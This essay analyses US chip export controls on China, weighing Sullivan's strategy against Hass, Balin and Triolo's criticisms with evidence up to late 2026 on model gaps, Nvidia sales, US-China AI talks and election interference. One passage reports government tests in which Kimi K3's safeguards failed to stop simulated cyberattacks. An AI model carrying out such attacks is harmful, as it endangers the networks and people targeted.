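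By the end of 2024, Geoffrey Gertz, also of CNAS, thought the strategy was failing. He wrote in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024) that the Biden administration was trying to transform the geopolitics of technology without upsetting the global economic order, and was achieving neither. He expected Trump's officials to take the tools Biden's officials had used cautiously and apply them at full force. He was only partly right, because the Trump administration tightened the rules on the H20 and on overseas data centres but also offered China a better chip than Biden had allowed.

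Triolo argues that the "small yard" of restricted technologies was large from the beginning. He says Sullivan treated computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, which brought in whole supply chains, including those for wind turbines and electric cars. This overstates what Sullivan said. Sullivan called leadership in all three fields a security imperative, but his examples were chips when he asked for the largest possible lead.

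The limits themselves are better evidence for Triolo's view. When the bureau drew its line at 16 or 14 nanometres in October 2022, the leading manufacturers were already producing chips at 7 and 5, and nobody in the industry considered the older process advanced. That line is a mistake if the goal is to protect only the frontier, but sensible if the goal is to keep China as far behind as possible. Triolo and the defenders of the controls therefore disagree about what the controls are for, as well as how much they should cover.

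New rules do not always restrict more kinds of technology. When the bureau covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2023 and rented computing power in 2026, it was mostly closing loopholes in its existing chip restrictions. The December 2024 controls on memory, software and machines more clearly widened the range of restricted technology. Triolo wants a narrower range, with limits that officials update regularly on technical advice. He also complains that the government never weighed the costs of the October 2022 controls against their benefits, which makes it hard to say whether any later extension was worthwhile.

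### Hass's reply

Hass answered Sullivan directly in an essay written during Trump's second term and published in the Brookings collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*. He thought the policy falsely assumed that the United States could control or heavily influence the pace of China's progress. China had state money to spend and produced four times as many science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates each year as the United States. He expected the two countries to develop AI "side-by-side", with neither likely to gain a decisive edge. The 2019 paper had made the same forecast, and Hass now used it to argue against a policy the US government had adopted.

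The first of Hass's two criticisms was that the controls had backfired by making Chinese firms less dependent on American products and setting off a national campaign for self-reliance. He conceded that China had wanted self-reliance long before October 2022, but argued that the campaign had since become larger and faster.

The second charge was that Washington had used up a threat it might need later. While China still bought the best American chips, its leaders had to consider that they could lose that supply if they attacked Taiwan. After the October 2022 export controls, they had much less of it left to lose.

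The threat may never have been a strong deterrent. Western governments warned Russia of severe sanctions before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it invaded anyway. Sullivan said the technology controls that followed had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, but those controls were punishment after deterrence had failed. A war over Taiwan would also probably stop production at the island's chip factories, whatever Washington decided. But China has far more trade to lose than Russia had, so the threat might have helped deter it alongside other threats.

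Supporters of the controls can use Hass's concession to argue that if China was going to replace American technology anyway, selling it the means would only help it do so sooner. The US government took this view in December 2024, when Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of export enforcement, said the new listings were meant to stop Chinese companies from using American technology to produce advanced chips at home.

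This is a strong argument for withholding manufacturing equipment, since one machine can help a Chinese factory make chips for years. It is weaker for finished chips, which can't make more chips, and each one that Nvidia sells in China may take a sale from a Chinese competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case to Trump, arguing that American companies could push back against Chinese rivals by competing abroad. But Chinese developers can also use those chips to train better models immediately. An American official worried mainly about China's future chip industry could allow chip sales and withhold the machines, while one worried about Chinese AI in the next few years would have to withhold both.

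## What events since 2022 show on the points in dispute

Sullivan's policy assumed that the United States could slow China down, and Hass doubted it. Four years of export controls have produced a good deal of evidence on this. Events since 2022 have also tested three of the 2019 paper's other concerns: the harm from cutting ties, the chance of agreeing on limits, and the effects of AI on politics and society.

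### Compute and the gap between models

Kyle Chan, Hass's colleague at Brookings, thought in June 2026 that US chip export controls were both working and backfiring. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he told Hass that the controls limited Chinese developers' compute and made it harder to train models as large as the American ones. Like Hass, he thought the controls had also spurred China's drive for self-reliance, which now extended to almost the whole chip supply chain, from design software to chemicals.

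Chan doubted that a Huawei chip would ever match one of Nvidia's. But Chinese companies could link more chips together, design models that need less computing, and look for alternatives to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a manufacturing step that uses machines made only in the Netherlands. He thought the resulting chips might be good enough for inference, which AI agents use heavily.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This fits Chan's account, but the controls are not the only possible cause, since the leading American developers can also raise far more money.

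The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Hass wrote that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. His figures appear to come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) both report a separate estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group.

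| Date | American lead on Arena | American lead, Bloomberg Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.3% | |
| February 2025 | 1.7% | |
| Early 2026 | 2.7% | about 15% |
| May 2026 | | about 9% |
| June 2026 | | 6% |
| October 2026 | | about 3% |

In early 2026 one estimate was more than five times the other, so the two clearly use different scales. The difference between Hass's 1.7 percent and Bloomberg's 3 percent therefore does not show that the gap has grown. On Arena, the gap had nearly closed by February 2025 and then widened a little. Bloomberg's estimate fell by about four-fifths during 2026. Both estimates are closer to Hass's forecast of two countries developing AI side by side than to Sullivan's hope for the largest possible lead.

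But a percentage lead on Arena means little by itself, because Arena uses Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. The top models score around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and a model with that lead should win about 56 percent of votes. Stanford HAI also warns that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect how well developers have adapted their models to the site.

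Researchers who measure the gap in months find a clearer American lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. In its data to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. According to NDTV, the institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

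The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at front-end coding on Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it far behind them at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, with 41 software flaws to exploit, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The United States still led in cyber capabilities, one of the few areas where Chan said it should keep a lead.

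By late October the gap had narrowed again. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model. Then American companies released stronger models. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on its index, five points above the previous high. Epoch had found in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the release equalled about four months of progress at that rate. Later in November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

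None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls, partly because Chinese developers may have trained on banned chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that this training might have taken place in data centres outside China.

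In at least one reported exception, the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). The model came out in June 2026 and by the end of the month was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between many companies' models. This ranking reflects popularity, which depends on price as well as ability.

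If smuggled and rented chips explain much of China's progress, the small gap is weak evidence of what the controls would do if they worked as intended. Supporters can cite the leaks as a reason for stricter enforcement, but critics can answer that a government that took four years to deal with rented chips will probably always be behind the latest workaround.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the comparison further because it lets a developer acquire some of a rival's abilities without paying for all the compute that went into them. Chinese models could therefore stay only a few months behind American ones even if the controls badly hurt their developers, though distillation is a poor way to overtake a rival. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington sees distillation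 as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The next year should better test whether US controls can slow China. The November 2026 rule on rented chips came as Washington was also trying to stop distillation. If both efforts succeed and China's lag grows well beyond seven months, supporters of the controls will have a much stronger case. If the lag stays where it is, Hass's view that the United States has little influence over China's pace will be hard to dispute. The result will still be hard to interpret, because Beijing has itself been keeping American chips out.

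### Lost sales and the map of two spheres

The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government restricted imports. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

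Hass and Balin had named this kind of pressure as a possible handicap for China. It is a handicap in the short run, because Chinese companies need more compute and cannot get better chips from just across the border. But it also gives Chinese chipmakers the customers and income they need to improve. R. David Edelman of MIT, who joined Chan on the podcast, asked whether American restrictions had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing enough to make such a costly policy possible, and said "we may never know."

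On 17 November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions or US politics could explain it. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes how the scandal around Huang had revived debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China.

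Nvidia had already reported a $4.5 billion charge in May 2025 for H20 stock and orders, after the government began requiring licences for that chip. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule on rented chips to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Kress replied that overall revenue would not suffer because customers were already waiting for the company's newer chips.

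US export controls may cost Nvidia little now and still cause the damage that Hass and Balin feared. As long as Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell a chip meant for a Chinese customer to somebody else. The damage would come later, once supply caught up with demand and Chinese chipmakers had a large protected market. Nvidia's sales during the next slump in AI spending will be a better measure of the cost than its sales during a boom.

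The paper's division of the world into two technological spheres has matched events poorly. Hass and Balin put the Middle East on the Chinese side, but governments and companies in the Gulf have wanted American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The paper also assigned Southeast Asia to China, but data centres there that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies belonged to both spheres, since they used American technology to serve Chinese customers.

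Chinese models have gained users in the United States. Chan said many American developers were "huge fans" of them because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Edelman said companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about running Chinese open-weight models but did so because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, when it handled about 85 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter has users in many countries and covers only part of the market, so this figure does not directly measure American use. Chinese developers also use American models, and Chan said they were especially fond of Anthropic's Claude.

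Hass and Balin imagined that each country would choose one side's technology as a whole. In practice, a company in California can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips without depending on the Chinese developer to keep it running. Some in Washington see a danger in this. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance.

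The worry behind Hass and Balin's division of countries into American and Chinese camps has held up better than the division itself. Edelman heard Europeans at the Munich Security Conference say they were anxious about depending on American AI companies because Washington might cut them off, though they were also wary of relying on Chinese technology. If allies buy less from American companies because they fear export controls, those companies lose customers in countries that Hass and Balin had counted as safely American.

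The rule on rented chips may produce some of the division that the paper predicted. Existing data centres abroad have until February 2027 to get a licence, give up their large Chinese customers or switch to other companies' chips. If data centres in Malaysia or Thailand order many Huawei chips after that date, that would be good evidence that the controls are splitting the market. If they drop their Chinese customers instead, the American side of the market will have grown.

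### Agreement between rivals

In November 2024 Biden and Xi pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The chip controls had been in force for two years, and the Biden administration announced another large package within weeks. A president could evidently restrict China's access to AI chips and still reach an agreement with Xi about AI.

Edelman described the origins of the pledge in the same Brookings collection as Hass's essay. He wrote that around 2020, serious defence officials in both capitals suspected the other side of putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, or close to it. Hass and Balin had described a very similar danger, in which secrecy leads each government to assume the worst. Non-officials kept a discussion going under US presidents of both parties while the governments had no formal talks, and quiet diplomacy later turned it into a commitment.

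Hass and Balin had recommended such Track II talks for political interference, but the talks succeeded on a more dangerous subject. The two governments did not need to build goodwill through easier projects first. According to Edelman, relations were so bad that even a statement of common sense had become necessary. Edelman was involved in this work himself. He told Hass on the podcast that they had long worked together on how AI could turn a military misunderstanding into a war.

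Patricia Kim, another contributor to the collection, described the pledge as a promise to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, but the words Edelman quoted cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let AI interpret radar signals and advise its leader in a crisis without breaking the pledge. The pledge has no means of verification and probably didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted. CNAS doubts that the two countries would give up a real military advantage, so the pledge is only weak evidence against its view.

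The United States and China widened their contacts on AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

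US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). An unwritten understanding lets each government decide later what was agreed. "Taking part" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches the system on.

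These events support Hass and Balin's advice to talk while competing, but they count against a stronger claim that Hass made later. He warned that leaders who saw AI only as a race would come to view every action as a threat. Washington pursued the largest possible lead, but the talks continued. Hass could reply, though nobody can test this directly, that a better relationship would have produced more than one sentence on nuclear weapons and some unpublished assurances.

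If officials used the incident channel in a crisis, that would be much stronger evidence than another joint statement. Edelman gave the example of a plane shot down by an air defence system that used some AI, where no one could explain what had happened and there was little time to talk. It is unclear from the September announcement whether officials would use the channel for military incidents at all.

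The two governments could also discuss the misuse of AI by others. Kim argued that both have reason to fear terrorists and rogue states with access to powerful AI. The tests of Kimi K3 made this danger more concrete. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to break into. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, and Chinese companies have networks to protect too.

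### Elections and social cooperation

In 2019, Hass and Balin knew of no public evidence that China had used AI to interfere in American politics, but some has appeared since. Diana Fu, also writing in the Brookings collection, describes AI-generated fakes that misrepresent the positions of American politicians whom Beijing dislikes. Other AI-made images and videos portray the United States as a violent society, or present American weapons research as the cause of disasters such as the Maui wildfires.

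Fu still considers China's use of AI in American elections "quite restrained" compared with Russia's. China's interference in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections relied mostly on older methods, including economic inducements and long-term ties with chosen politicians. Her account includes nothing like the automated calls to swing voters that Hass and Balin described. She blames much of America's vulnerability on Washington, which has weakened the agencies that guard against foreign interference and left technology companies largely unregulated. Researchers cannot tell from the number of fakes whether they changed any votes. They would need to compare voters who saw the fakes with similar voters who did not.

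The paper's example of cooperation, Baidu's membership in the Partnership on AI, did not last. The Chinese search company joined the American-led group, which works on AI ethics and safety, in October 2018 as its first Chinese member. Baidu left in 2020, as Wired reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, so the October 2022 controls cannot have been the cause.
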